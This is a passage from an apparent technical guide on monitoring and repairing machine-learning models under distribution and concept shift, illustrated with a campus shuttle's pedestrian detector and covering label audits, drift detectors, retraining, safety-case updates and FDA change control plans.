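The shuttle's OOD detector can't detect that the university now counts e-scooter riders as cyclists, so the developers need another way to find out. The simplest way is for the university to tell them, since a written rule has an author and a date. But people also change how they use a label without announcing it. Sometimes nobody decides on the change, for example when familiar symptoms start to come from a different disease.

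### Why inputs alone are not enough

Imagine two campuses with the same paths, people and weather. On the first, e-scooter riders still count as pedestrians, and on the second they count as cyclists (the shuttle's numbers are again illustrative). A monitor receives the camera images and the detector's outputs from each campus, but no labels. The images have the same distribution, P(x), on both campuses. The detector calculates its outputs from the images, so these have the same distribution too. Whatever the monitor does with this data, its chance of raising an alarm must be equal in the two cases:

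P(alarm | old rule) = P(alarm | new rule)

A monitor that detected 95% of such changes would therefore also raise an alarm 95% of the time when nothing had changed. More images wouldn't help, because their distribution would be the same either way.

For the same reason, the monitor cannot estimate the error rate. The true rate is 2% on the first campus and about 6% on the second, but the monitor has no basis for giving different estimates. Even the best single estimate, 4%, is off by two percentage points on both. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that, for an arbitrary classifier, labelled old data and unlabelled new data determine accuracy only when an assumption about the shift leaves only one possible P(y|x).

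*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to classifiers that can return several labels when they are unsure. A detector that returned "pedestrian or cyclist" for every rider would be right under either rule, but the planner would always have to allow for both possibilities. Han and colleagues construct pairs of worlds like the two campuses and prove that if a method uses no new labels and is reliable for every class in both worlds, it must return more labels than necessary in one of them.

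*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) calls labels superfluous for detecting drift and proposes to track P(y|x) indirectly. Indirect tracking can work only when the inputs change too, and *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) warns that one change can occur without the other or differ from it in severity. If the university issued its rule in December, a monitor might raise an alarm because of the dark mornings, and the developers could fix the night images without learning about the rule.

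### Estimates that rely on an assumption

Developers can estimate accuracy without new labels if they make the right assumption. Suppose everyone on the campus is either a pedestrian or a cyclist, one person in ten is a cyclist, and the detector classifies 98% of each group correctly. The detector then outputs "cyclist" for 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 11.6% of people. In October, this share rises to 30.8%.

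One explanation is label shift, with more cyclists who look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) shows that the detector's chance of giving each output for each true label then stays the same. The new share of cyclists, q, must satisfy

0.98q + 0.02(1 − q) = 0.308

which gives q = 0.30. The error rate is still 2%.

The other explanation is covariate shift. There may be more people who look like cyclists, including pedestrians leaning over pushchairs, while each kind of image has the same right label as often as before. In the old data, 15.5% of the detector's "cyclist" outputs and 0.2% of its "pedestrian" outputs were wrong. If those proportions still hold, the new error rate is

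0.308 × 0.155 + 0.692 × 0.002 = 0.049

The outputs fit both explanations, but the error rate is within the safety case's 2% limit under one and above 4% under the other. Garg and colleagues give a similar example in which the two assumptions lead to different error rates for every possible classifier. They conclude that no single method can work for all kinds of shift.

Garg and colleagues' own method, Average Thresholded Confidence, estimates a classifier's error rate from its confidence scores. The detector gets 2% of the shuttle team's held-back images wrong, so the team would choose a confidence threshold that 2% of those images fall below. If 5% of December's images fell below the threshold, the estimated error rate would be 5%. They found that these estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods across many image and text data sets. But the e-scooter rule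 changes neither the images nor the confidence scores, so the estimate would stay at 2% while the true error rate rose to 6%.

Other estimators make different assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) describes one that requires users to say roughly which features have shifted and another that assumes the label frequencies are known. These assumptions are often reasonable, but a team can't confirm them from the unlabelled data. Cyclists may look different in winter coats, which breaks the label-shift assumption, and a new labelling rule breaks the covariate-shift assumption by definition.

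### Auditing a random sample

The shuttle's team can get around the problem by having people label a random sample of encounters. Suppose annotators label 20 of each day's 500 encounters and compare their answers with the detector's. To notice a rise in the error rate from p₀ = 2% to p₁ = 6%, using a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the team needs about

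n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]² ≈ 116

labels, or about six days' work. The formula treats the error count as normally distributed, which is a rough approximation because the team expects only two or three errors at the old rate. An exact calculation gives 131 labels, with an alarm if six or more are errors.

If nothing changes and the team repeats the 116-label test every six days, it should expect a false alarm about once every four months. Reducing the chance of a false alarm to 1% per test would space them more than two years apart on average, but each test would take 173 labels, or nearly nine days. During those days the shuttle would keep making about 20 extra errors a day.

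The annotators have to use the current definition. If nobody has told them about the new rule, they will label riders as pedestrians, as the detector does, and measure an error rate of 2%. An audit can show that the detector no longer matches the annotators' definition, but someone still has to check that their definition matches the university's.

A random sample is also an inefficient way to check a small group. Only about five of the 116 encounters would be with e-scooter riders, although nearly all the extra errors come from them. If the team also labelled five "pedestrians" a day whom the shuttle had measured at over 10 kilometres an hour, it would probably find the problem on the first day. Even two errors among five riders would be very unlikely at the old 2% error rate. The random sample is still needed to detect changes that affect a group nobody suspects.

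Getting reliable results for every class takes more labels. Han and colleagues study how many are needed to reset a separate confidence threshold for each class. Halving the tolerated error in those thresholds takes about four times as many labels, and the number needed per class grows slowly with the number of classes. Rare classes also take more work, because the team has to go through many encounters to find enough examples. Even so, Liu, Wang and colleagues found in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* that a small labelled sample from the new conditions "goes a long way".

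### Testing after every label

Drift detectors don't wait for a fixed number of labels. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) treats a model's errors like faults on a production line:

1. After label i, calculate the error rate so far, p_i, and its standard error, s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i).
2. Remember the values p_min and s_min from the point where p_i + s_i was lowest.
3. Issue a warning if p_i + s_i rises to p_min + 2s_min.
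4. Signal drift if it rises to p_min + 3s_min.

DDM usually waits for 30 labels before it starts. With a true error rate of 2%, there is a 55% chance of no errors in the first 30 labels. Both minimum values are then zero, so the first error triggers a false alarm. The shuttle's team can avoid this by starting the detector with a long record of labels from before release. A variant, EDDM, tracks the average distance between errors, which would fall from about 50 labels to about 17.

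Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) compares recent results with older ones:

1. Add each result to a window of the last n results, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.
2. Split the window at many points into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁.
3. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a limit ε at any split, signal a change and drop the oldest results.

The usual practical version sets the limit at

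ε = √(2σ²L/m) + 2L/(3m)

where L = ln(2 ln(n)/δ), 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, σ² is the variance of the results in the window, and δ controls how readily the method raises false alarms. A smaller δ means fewer false alarms but a longer wait.

The table shows how long each method would take to signal a rise from 2% to 6%, with δ = 0.05, if exactly 6% of the new labels were errors.

| Labels before the change | DDM | ADWIN |
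|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 275 labels (14 days) | 729 labels (36 days) |
| 10,000 | 742 labels (37 days) | 332 labels (17 days) |

A long record slows DDM because thousands of old correct answers dilute the new errors, but it speeds up ADWIN by giving a more precise estimate of the older error rate to compare with the recent one. The team could also act on DDM's warning, which would come after six days in the first row, but would then have to investigate more false alarms.

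DDM and ADWIN are both slower than the six-day audit in this example, partly because they test so often that they need stricter limits. They also have to estimate the normal rate from the data, while the audit starts with a known 2% limit. They are more useful when developers have no fixed limit, or when labels arrive continuously at no extra cost.

None of these methods can identify the kind of shift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls the connection between a model's errors and changes in P(y|x) "rather vague" and concludes that error-based detection is unsuitable for monitoring in general. Dark mornings can raise the error rate without any change in the right labels. A new rule can also leave the error rate unchanged, if it makes some old errors correct and an equal number of correct answers wrong. Error-based tests are still worth running for the shuttle, because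 its safety case limits the error rate whatever the cause.

### Labels that arrive late or that the system has altered

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that DDM, EDDM and ADWIN need labels immediately or almost immediately. The shuttle's annotators can label an image the day it is recorded, but a bank may have to wait until a customer notices a fraudulent payment. *STUDD* (2021) notes that labels may arrive too late, cover only some cases, or never arrive. If the shuttle's labels came 30 days late, the six-day audit would finish on day 36, after about 720 extra errors instead of 120.

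When labels are expensive, *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) proposes testing in two stages and requesting labels only to confirm a suspected change. It notes that change detectors that don't use labels tend to raise false alarms, which the second stage can filter out. But if the first stage uses only the images and the object detector's outputs, the e-scooter rule would never trigger a request, so a small random audit should continue even when the first stage finds nothing.

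The problem is harder when the system's own actions affect the labels. One of the sepsis studies described earlier used a label that depends partly on which tests and drugs doctors order. An alert may prompt a doctor to order them, which makes the patient more likely to be labeled as having sepsis and the alert more likely to count as correct. Or early treatment may prevent the organ failure that the label also requires, so a useful alert counts as a false alarm. The measured error rate can therefore rise or fall when doctors change how they respond to alerts, even if the disease has not changed.

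A bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent. It could let a small random share of low-value suspicious payments through and see what happens, but a hospital could not ethically withhold treatment to learn the outcome. Labels are safer when they are based on information recorded before the system acted. The shuttle's audit mostly avoids the problem because braking doesn't change whether someone is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The problem would still affect a test of the planner's predictions, since someone about to cross may wait after seeing the shuttle slow down.

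### Splitting a rise in errors

Once the team knows that errors have increased, it needs to know how much of the increase comes from new conditions and how much from changed labels. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure this by changing one at a time. Let P be the old data and Q the new. R_P(x) is the model's average error on input x under the old labels, and R_Q(x) is its average error under the new ones. Researchers can compare R_P and R_Q only on inputs that occur in both data sets, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. The increase in the error rate is then the sum of three terms:

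(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first term is the effect of moving from the old inputs to the shared ones, the second is the effect of changing the labels, and the third is the effect of moving from the shared inputs to the new ones. To estimate S, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new. Inputs it can't confidently assign to either group are common to both.

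Suppose 90% of the shuttle's old encounters were in daylight and 10% in the dark, but December's are split evenly. Under the old rule, the detector's error rate is 1% in daylight and 11% in the dark. The e-scooter rule raises both rates by about four percentage points.

| Inputs | Daylight | Dark | Error, old rule | Error, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 10% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Shared | 79% | 21% | 3.1% | 7.1% |
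| December | 50% | 50% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

The error rate has risen by eight points, from 2% to 10%. Going from old to shared inputs adds 1.1 points, changing the rule adds 4.0, and going from shared to December inputs adds 2.9. Half of the increase therefore comes from the change in P(x) and half from the change in P(y|x). If the team did nothing but collect more images of dark mornings, it could remove at most half of the increase.

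The calculation needs some labels from December, but far fewer than training a new model does. It can also make it seem that a label's meaning has changed when it hasn't. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, without using their education as an input. Its accuracy was 70% there but 61% in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to a change in P(y|x). "Employed" meant the same in both states, but people in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment. With education as an input, a model trained in West Virginia reached 70% in Maryland too. A large second term can therefore mean that the model lacks an important input.

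Another experiment shows that a remedy for one kind of shift can cause the other. It tested a training method designed to make a network represent old and new satellite images similarly. The method reduced the loss due to changed inputs but increased the loss due to a changed relationship between the network's features and the labels. The resulting model did no better on the new images than one trained in the ordinary way.

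*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers separate statistical tests for changes in P(x), P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x). These tests could show that the rule had changed some labels even if it had little effect on the error rate.

### Which kind of shift is more common

The most detailed evidence comes from tabular data about people, traffic and taxi journeys. Liu and colleagues applied Cai and colleagues' method to 169 pairs of data sets in which a model's accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points from the first data set to the second. In their introduction, they attribute 80% of these losses primarily to changes in P(y|x), while in their results section they report that such changes accounted for over half the loss in 87.2% of pairs. For a model moved from New York's taxi data to Bogotá's, they accounted for all of a 16-point loss.

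A later version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised August 2025), covers eight data sets and 172 pairs and still finds that changes in P(y|x) are the most common. Training methods designed to cope with shifts did no better than ordinary ones.

These results don't mean that most deployed systems will suffer from redefined labels. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing inputs explain much of the pattern, as in the employment example. Nearly all the pairs also compare different places, whereas a system used in one place is exposed to changes over time. In the only comparison over time among the original study's main examples, from 2010 to 2017, accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and only 13% of that loss came from changes in P(y|x). This comparison is the most similar to a system in long use, though a single comparison can't establish a rule.

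Images may also behave differently from tables. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which tests 7,650 shifts between places, explains that changes in P(x) dominate in computer vision because people label images consistently. A picture usually shows enough to identify a bicycle, but a hospital record may omit something that affects the diagnosis. The shuttle's team should therefore expect most new errors to come from changed conditions, unless someone changes a rule like the one for e-scooters.

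Liu and colleagues also describe a way to find which cases have changed. They train one model on the old labels and another on the new ones, then fit a simple decision tree to find where the two models' predictions differ. Their income models for California and Puerto Rico differed most for college-educated people in business and education jobs. The shuttle's team could apply the same method to measured speed and posture, and might find that the predictions differ mainly for people who move fast while standing upright.

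### Naming the concepts whose frequency moved

Changes in the inputs are easier to act on if the team can describe them in words. Concept bottleneck shift detection, which Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Failing Conceptually*, uses the first part of a concept bottleneck model to do this. It predicts named concepts for a set of old inputs and a set of new ones, then runs a statistical test on each concept. If t_i is the test statistic for concept i, its share of the total change is

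t_i / Σ_j t_j

For the shuttle, the statistics might be 0.36 for "headlights", 0.18 for "hood" and 0.06 for "bicycle". Headlights would get a score of 60%, hoods 30% and bicycles 10%. The scores are relative, so a concept that changed only a little can still score high if the others barely changed.

Wijaya and colleagues tested the method on two collections of computer-generated shapes. When they changed the shapes' sizes, the method ranked "scale" highest, and when they moved the shapes, it ranked the two position concepts highest. A rival method that used only the final outputs of an ordinary classifier often missed such changes, probably because the classifier had discarded information irrelevant to its task. But these were simple drawings with every concept labelled, and the model still predicted one concept, rotation, correctly only 52% of the time.

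Wijaya and colleagues call a change that affects one of these concepts a "concept shift", although it is a change in P(x). The method can't detect the e-scooter rule, and it can't name a concept missing from its list. It would be most useful for explaining the part of a rise in errors that is due to the inputs, after the team has separated that part from the rest.

### When opponents cause the change

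Malware writers have a reason to make detectors fail, and they can rewrite code, hide information or copy features of harmless apps to do it. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoumniBot, an Android trojan that disguises the file describing an app's components and permissions.

Their data set contains 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, and covers 1,380 malware families. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for testing, and tested them on later apps without retraining. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a method based on decision trees. F1 combines precision and recall in one score.

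| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | Under 2% | 2.7% |
| 2016 and 2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018 to 2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The detector missed far more malware but flagged slightly fewer harmless apps. A company that judged it by complaints about false alarms would have thought it was improving. F1 partly recovered between 2019 and 2022, then fell sharply again from 2023 to 2024. On API Graph, an older data set, LightGBM's F1 fell from 86% to 67% and then stayed at about 68%, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the data.

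Some of the fall in F1 may come from how Haque and colleagues built the data set. They aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps each year but found too little malware in 2017 and from 2023 onwards. F1 tends to fall when malware is scarcer, even if the detector still catches the same share. Two of the sharpest drops were in 2017 and 2024. The share of malware missed doesn't depend on this balance, so it is better evidence that the detector had become outdated.

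It is less clear how much of the loss was concept shift. Haque and colleagues define concept drift as a gradual change in the distribution of features, so their results don't separate changes in P(x) from changes in P(y|x). Both probably changed. A new malware family brings new combinations of features, which changes P(x). When malware copies a harmless app closely enough, the same features become more likely to belong to malware, which changes P(y|x).

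Haque and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and harmless if none did, and they discarded apps flagged by one to three. Malware that no antivirus program flagged would therefore count as harmless, and the most ambiguous apps are missing from the test.

Attackers can also adapt to the monitor. If a company watches only for unusual features, they have a reason to make malware whose monitored features look normal. An in-depth audit of randomly chosen apps would be harder to evade, because attackers can't know which apps the analysts will choose.

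## Updating the concepts, the model and the safety case

Suppose an audit shows that the shuttle's error rate is now 6%, and the team traces the extra errors to the new e-scooter rule (the shuttle's numbers are again illustrative). A proper repair will take weeks, because people have to relabel images, retrain the detector and test it again. Until then, the safety case contains a false claim about a vehicle that carries passengers every day, so the team should first limit the harm.

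### Limiting the harm

The quickest measure is a temporary rule outside the model. For example, the planner could treat any "pedestrian" moving faster than 10 kilometres an hour as a cyclist. The rule would also apply to some runners, which does little harm. It would miss a rider waiting at the kerb, so the shuttle should also slow down on shared paths. If that isn't enough, the team can narrow the ODD to roads where e-scooters may not go, much as Waymo kept its cars off faster roads during floods. If the risk is still too high, the team has to withdraw the shuttle.

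Going back to an earlier version of the software helps only when an update caused the problem, as in Waymo's school-bus failures. It would not help the shuttle, because every earlier version of its detector also learned the old rule.

Restricting how a system operates can sometimes replace retraining. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers can do this and change the scope of the safety case to match, but acknowledges that they have no guidance on when to choose restriction over collecting data or labelling subclasses. Restriction probably suits rare conditions such as fog better than it suits e-scooters, which account for one encounter in 25.

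### Matching the repair to the cause

If familiar things have only become more or less common, the team can correct the detector's probabilities without retraining it:

p_new(y|x) ∝ p_old(y|x) × q(y)/p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of label y in the training data and q(y) is its share now. Suppose cyclists go from 10% to 30% of the people on campus, and the detector gives a blurred figure a 0.40 chance of being a cyclist. The correction multiplies 0.40 by 0.3/0.1 to get 1.20, and multiplies the 0.60 for "pedestrian" by 0.7/0.9 to get 0.47. The new probability of "cyclist" is 1.20 divided by their sum, 1.67, which is 0.72.

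The correction has almost no effect for an e-scooter rider. If the new rule raises the share of cyclists from 10% to 14%, the correction raises a probability of 0.05 for "cyclist" to only 0.07.

The team needs new labelled images of dark mornings. It could give its few dark images more weight in training, but 50 images with 20 times the weight still show only 50 scenes.

For a novel class such as electric unicycles, the team first decides whether the shuttle should treat riders differently from everyone in the existing classes. If not, the team can widen the definition of "cyclist". If so, it needs to add a class and should search the old images for unicycles that annotators ignored or labelled as something else. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2022) uses the Mapillary collection of street scenes as an example of a similar change. The 2017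 version had a catch-all class, which the 2021 version split into classes such as "traffic island" and "temporary barrier".

Concept shift requires a new written definition and new labels for old examples. Teams may be tempted to add new data without relabelling the old.

### Why new images alone don't teach a new rule

If the training data contain 400 images of e-scooter riders labelled "pedestrian" and the team adds 600 similar images labelled "cyclist", the detector learns to give such riders a 0.6 probability of "cyclist", as it would with annotators' split votes. With only 200 new images, that probability would be 0.33, and the detector would still classify the riders as pedestrians. The team would need 7,600 new images to reduce the share labelled under the old rule to 5%.

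The detector might also learn a pattern that fits both rules. If the old images date from summer and the new ones from December, it can learn to label e-scooter riders as pedestrians in daylight and cyclists in the dark. This mistake would improve its score in ordinary testing if the held-back images contain the same mixture of labels, whereas a detector that followed the new rule perfectly would appear to get 40% of riders wrong.

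The team therefore has to correct the old labels in both the training and test images. Checking 10,000 pedestrian images at ten seconds each takes about 28 hours. A vision-language model could pick out the likely riders for people to check first. If it picked out 400 images and people found no riders in a random 1,000 of the other 9,600, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 29 of those 9,600 showed riders.

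### When old labels are still useful

Relabelling is not always the best use of annotators' time. Lin and colleagues studied what to do when a broad class splits into narrower ones. They used wildlife photographs from iNaturalist in two stages, each with 50,000 training images. The labels covered 123 biological orders in the first stage and 810 species in the second.

| Training method | Accuracy on species |
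|---|---|
| New images only, starting from scratch | 65.4% |
| New images only, starting from the old model | 73.6% |
| Old and new images, each with its own labels | 83.0% |
| The same, but using the links between orders and species | 84.3% |
| All images with species labels, for comparison | 84.5% |

"Learning with an Evolving Class Ontology" concludes that a team with a fixed budget should label new images instead of relabelling old ones, because it ends up with more labelled data. This assumes that both kinds of labelling cost the same. The advice also relies on the old labels still being true. A photograph labelled "beetle" still shows a beetle after someone asks for the species, but under the e-scooter rule the old label "pedestrian" is false for every rider.

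The shuttle's team can get around this by separating what a thing is from how the shuttle must treat it. The detector would have the classes "person on foot", "person on a bicycle" and "person on an e-scooter", and a separate table would record which classes count as cyclists. If annotators applied the old label "pedestrian" consistently, it means "on foot or on an e-scooter" in the old images. The team could use those images as Lin and colleagues did, although it would still need exact labels for its test images. If the university changed the rule again, the team would only have to edit the table and test the shuttle's behaviour.

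On Mapillary, whose new version merged some old classes and split others, using the links between old and new labels gave no improvement over simple joint training. *CLEO* (2024) reports that methods designed for adding unrelated classes may also do badly when an existing class splits.

### How retraining goes wrong

A network that trains only on new examples can lose what it learned from old ones, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. The usual precaution is to train on old and new data together. In the iNaturalist experiment, including the old images also raised accuracy on the new classes by more than nine percentage points.

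The team can miss forgetting if it tests only in current conditions. Leaving the e-scooter rule aside, suppose retraining on December images cuts the detector's error rate in the dark from 11% to 4% but raises it in daylight from 1% to 2.5%. In December, when half of the encounters are in the dark, the overall rate falls from 6% to about 3.3%. By June, when 90% are in daylight, it is about 2.7%, above the 2% limit that the old detector would have met. The team should compare the two versions separately in each condition.

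A team short of labels may have the detector label its own recordings, then train it on those labels. The detector's mistakes about e-scooter riders become training labels, and each round makes it more confident in the old rule. A test against those labels would show almost no errors. Lin and colleagues used machine-made labels more safely. They had a model guess the species in the old photographs, then used the taxonomic orders that people had recorded to reject or improve guesses that didn't fit.

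Retraining can also break components that relied on the old classes. If the detector starts to output "person on an e-scooter", the planner needs a rule for that label. Adding a class can lower the probabilities of the others. Suppose a walker used to get 0.90 for "pedestrian", and the exponential of the new class's score is half the sum of the old classes' exponentials. Even if the old classes' scores stay the same, "pedestrian" falls to 0.90/1.5 = 0.60. A planner that slows down whenever no label reaches 0.80 would then slow down for ordinary walkers. The OOD detector also needs an update, because it measures distances from class averages computed with the old network.

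### Which evidence survives

A retrained detector is a new model, so evidence about the old one may no longer apply. Picardi and colleagues write that current practice would require a full reassessment and a new safety case after any retraining. They propose *transfer assurance*, in which some parts of the case stay fixed and developers reassess only the rest. It has three stages:

1. Before release, developers build the safety case and identify assumptions that could become false. They set up a monitor for these. For a speech recogniser trained on adult voices, it would respond to other voices.
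2. When a monitor or a developer signals a change, people judge its effect on the safety case and record their reasoning in a change impact report. They then choose a response that limits how much assurance work they have to repeat.
3. If the response includes retraining, developers retrain the model, repeat the affected assurance work and update the monitors.

The idea comes from transfer learning, in which developers keep most layers of a network fixed and retrain the others. If a new subclass appears, for example, developers have to justify the new data and labels. But Picardi and colleagues suggest that developers may not need to repeat the work on historic data or "frozen" parts of the model.

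This is more convincing for data than for models. A record of where an image came from doesn't change when a network does. But even if most layers are frozen, the retrained ones can change the answer for any input, so the team has to measure the detector's error rates again. For the shuttle, the division might look like this:

| Evidence | After adding dark images | After the e-scooter rule |
|---|---|---|
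| Records of how the team collected old images | Still valid | Still valid |
| Checks on the old labels | Still valid | Invalid for e-scooter riders |
| Detector's error rates | Measure again | Relabel the test images, then measure again |
| Tests of the planner with the detector | Repeat | Revise for the new rule, then repeat |

Picardi and colleagues offer no tested example of a complete update, and acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for redoing only part of the safety assurance when a model learns incrementally. Until someone shows that a frozen part of a model can support a safety claim by itself, it seems wise to save effort only on the data and to repeat all the behavioural tests.

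### Tracing a change to the claims it affects

A safety case can contain hundreds of pieces of evidence, and someone has to find the ones a change affects. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, propose automating part of this search. Their method starts with a safety case drawn as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence and assumptions at the ends of the branches. Developers turn each piece of evidence into a measurement or a logical formula and give it tags that describe its subject. When something changes, they search for the relevant tags, and the software highlights evidence that has become invalid.

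Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera to decide when to brake. The safety case claims that braking for an object that isn't there is a nuisance and not a danger, because whatever is following will have room to stop. In simplified form, the formula is

d(t) ≥ d_B and false alarm at t → d(t′) > 0 for every t′ from t to t + t_B

Here d is the distance to the follower, d_B is the follower's maximum braking distance, and t_B is the longest time the factory vehicle needs to stop. The formula's tags include "rear-agent" and "braking distance". If the company moves the vehicle to a factory with heavier trolleys, which take longer to stop, it can find the formula by searching for either tag.

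The example also shows how automation can mislead. The safe distance is in the "if" part of the formula, so the formula stays true when a trolley follows too closely, but it no longer rules out a collision. The software would have to check the distance as a separate assumption.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty in updating a safety case. If all the evidence still holds, developers only update the stored values. If some of it fails, they try to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. If the argument no longer fits, people probably have to rewrite it. This would happen if the camera software switched from detecting objects to classifying every part of the image.

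They built a research prototype but report no measurements of how many affected claims it finds or misses. For the e-scooter rule, a search for "pedestrian" would find the detector's error rates but miss the planner's assumption about walking pace if someone had tagged that only as "prediction". Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating some of the original tests in case the argument has gaps.

### Changes a regulator can approve in advance

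Manufacturers of medical devices in the US generally need new approval for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can instead approve some future changes along with the original device, through a *predetermined change control plan*. The guidance now in force is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It calls for the same three parts as FDA's December 2024 edition, which describes them as follows:

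1. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It also states how often updates will happen and whether every device will get the same one.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, their combined effect, and any effect on the device's other functions.

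If an update misses a pass mark and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record it and not release the update. The 2024 edition also recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the latest version. This prevents small losses from adding up. With an allowance of ten percentage points, three successive updates that each lost four points would all pass when compared with the previous version, but the third would be 12 points worse than the original.

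Changes that may qualify include better performance after retraining on new data from the same population, use with new makes of scanner or camera, and improvements for a subgroup that previously had too little data. All of them must keep the device within its intended use. In one of the 2024 edition's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer can retrain software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays so that it finds more of them. But the manufacturer needs a new submission to add detection of collapsed lungs, even if the software detects them just as accurately.

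These plans are still uncommon. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had one.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update under such a plan. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 2 added the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as inputs. Version 1 is still used for patients without a lung measurement. On the same 300 patients, version 2 detected 37 of the 83 cases, compared with 34 for version 1. Version 2 also correctly ruled out the disease in 191 of the other 217 patients, compared with 188 for version 1.

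The plan allowed the share of cases detected to fall by up to ten percentage points, which is generous for a model that started at 41%. The 95% interval for the change ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so version 2 passed easily but may be no better than version 1. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer, and the team reused the patients from the study that supported version 1's authorisation. Under the 2024 edition, manufacturers should explain how they will prevent bias when they use test data more than once.

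The comparison was simple because the reference diagnoses stayed the same. Redefining the target concept is much harder to fit into a plan. In another invented example from the 2024 edition, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. Its plan allows the retraining, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer) from the one in the plan, so it needs a new submission. An unplanned redefinition of the condition itself would presumably need one too. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the 2025 edition also explains when a change requires a new submission.

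A planned redefinition is less clear-cut. The 2024 edition includes a question about whether the reference standard for an update differs from the original one, which suggests that a difference does not automatically disqualify the update. A company that expected a new medical definition of sepsis might therefore be able to describe it in the plan, along with the relabelling and tests it would require. But the FDA would have to be able to judge the change in advance, and the alarm's intended use would have to stay the same.

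No manufacturer can do this for a definition nobody has foreseen. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* discusses plans to introduce this kind of approval for medical devices in the EU, and notes that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate the changes they will need. If the shuttle's regulator adopted the same approach, it could approve retraining for dark mornings in advance, but the team would have to return for approval of the e-scooter rule.

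## What assurance frameworks ask for, and how to judge the evidence

When the shuttle's team returns for approval of the e-scooter rule, an assessor from outside the team has to decide whether to accept the revised safety case. Several frameworks describe what a safety case should contain, but they rarely set pass marks. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network for safety engineers, deliberately uses words like "appropriate" and "suitable" in its objectives for autonomous systems and expects developers to justify their interpretation of them. The assessor therefore has to judge the developers' argument as well as check that the documents exist.

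### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, the machine-learning assurance guidance mentioned earlier, is a voluntary method with six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. At each stage, developers produce evidence and use it to fill in part of a standard argument.

| Stage | What developers have to show | Example from the shuttle |
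|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which safety requirements the model has to meet, and in what environment | The detector must classify people on campus well enough for the planner to avoid them |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits that preserve the intent of those requirements | At most 2% misclassified, across the specified light and weather |
| 3. Data | Data good enough to train and test such a model | Images of every class in those conditions |
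| 4. Learning | A suitable type of model and training process | A log of why the team chose this detector |
| 5. Verification | Independent evidence that the model meets its requirements | Tests on images the developers have never used |
| 6. Deployment | The model still meets them in the real system, and someone deals with assumptions that become false | Tests on the shuttle's own computer, then regular audits |

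The data stage produces three datasets. Developers use one to build the model and another to compare candidate models. They don't get access to the third, the verification data, until they have chosen a model. The verification data doesn't have to be balanced or complete, and it should contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases.

AMLAS judges data by four properties. *Relevance* means that the data match the system's equipment and the place where it will operate. *Completeness* means that they include the listed environmental features for every class. *Accuracy* concerns errors in collecting, processing and labelling the data, and *balance* means having enough examples of each class. The argument about data then has this structure:

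- **Main claim:** the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient.
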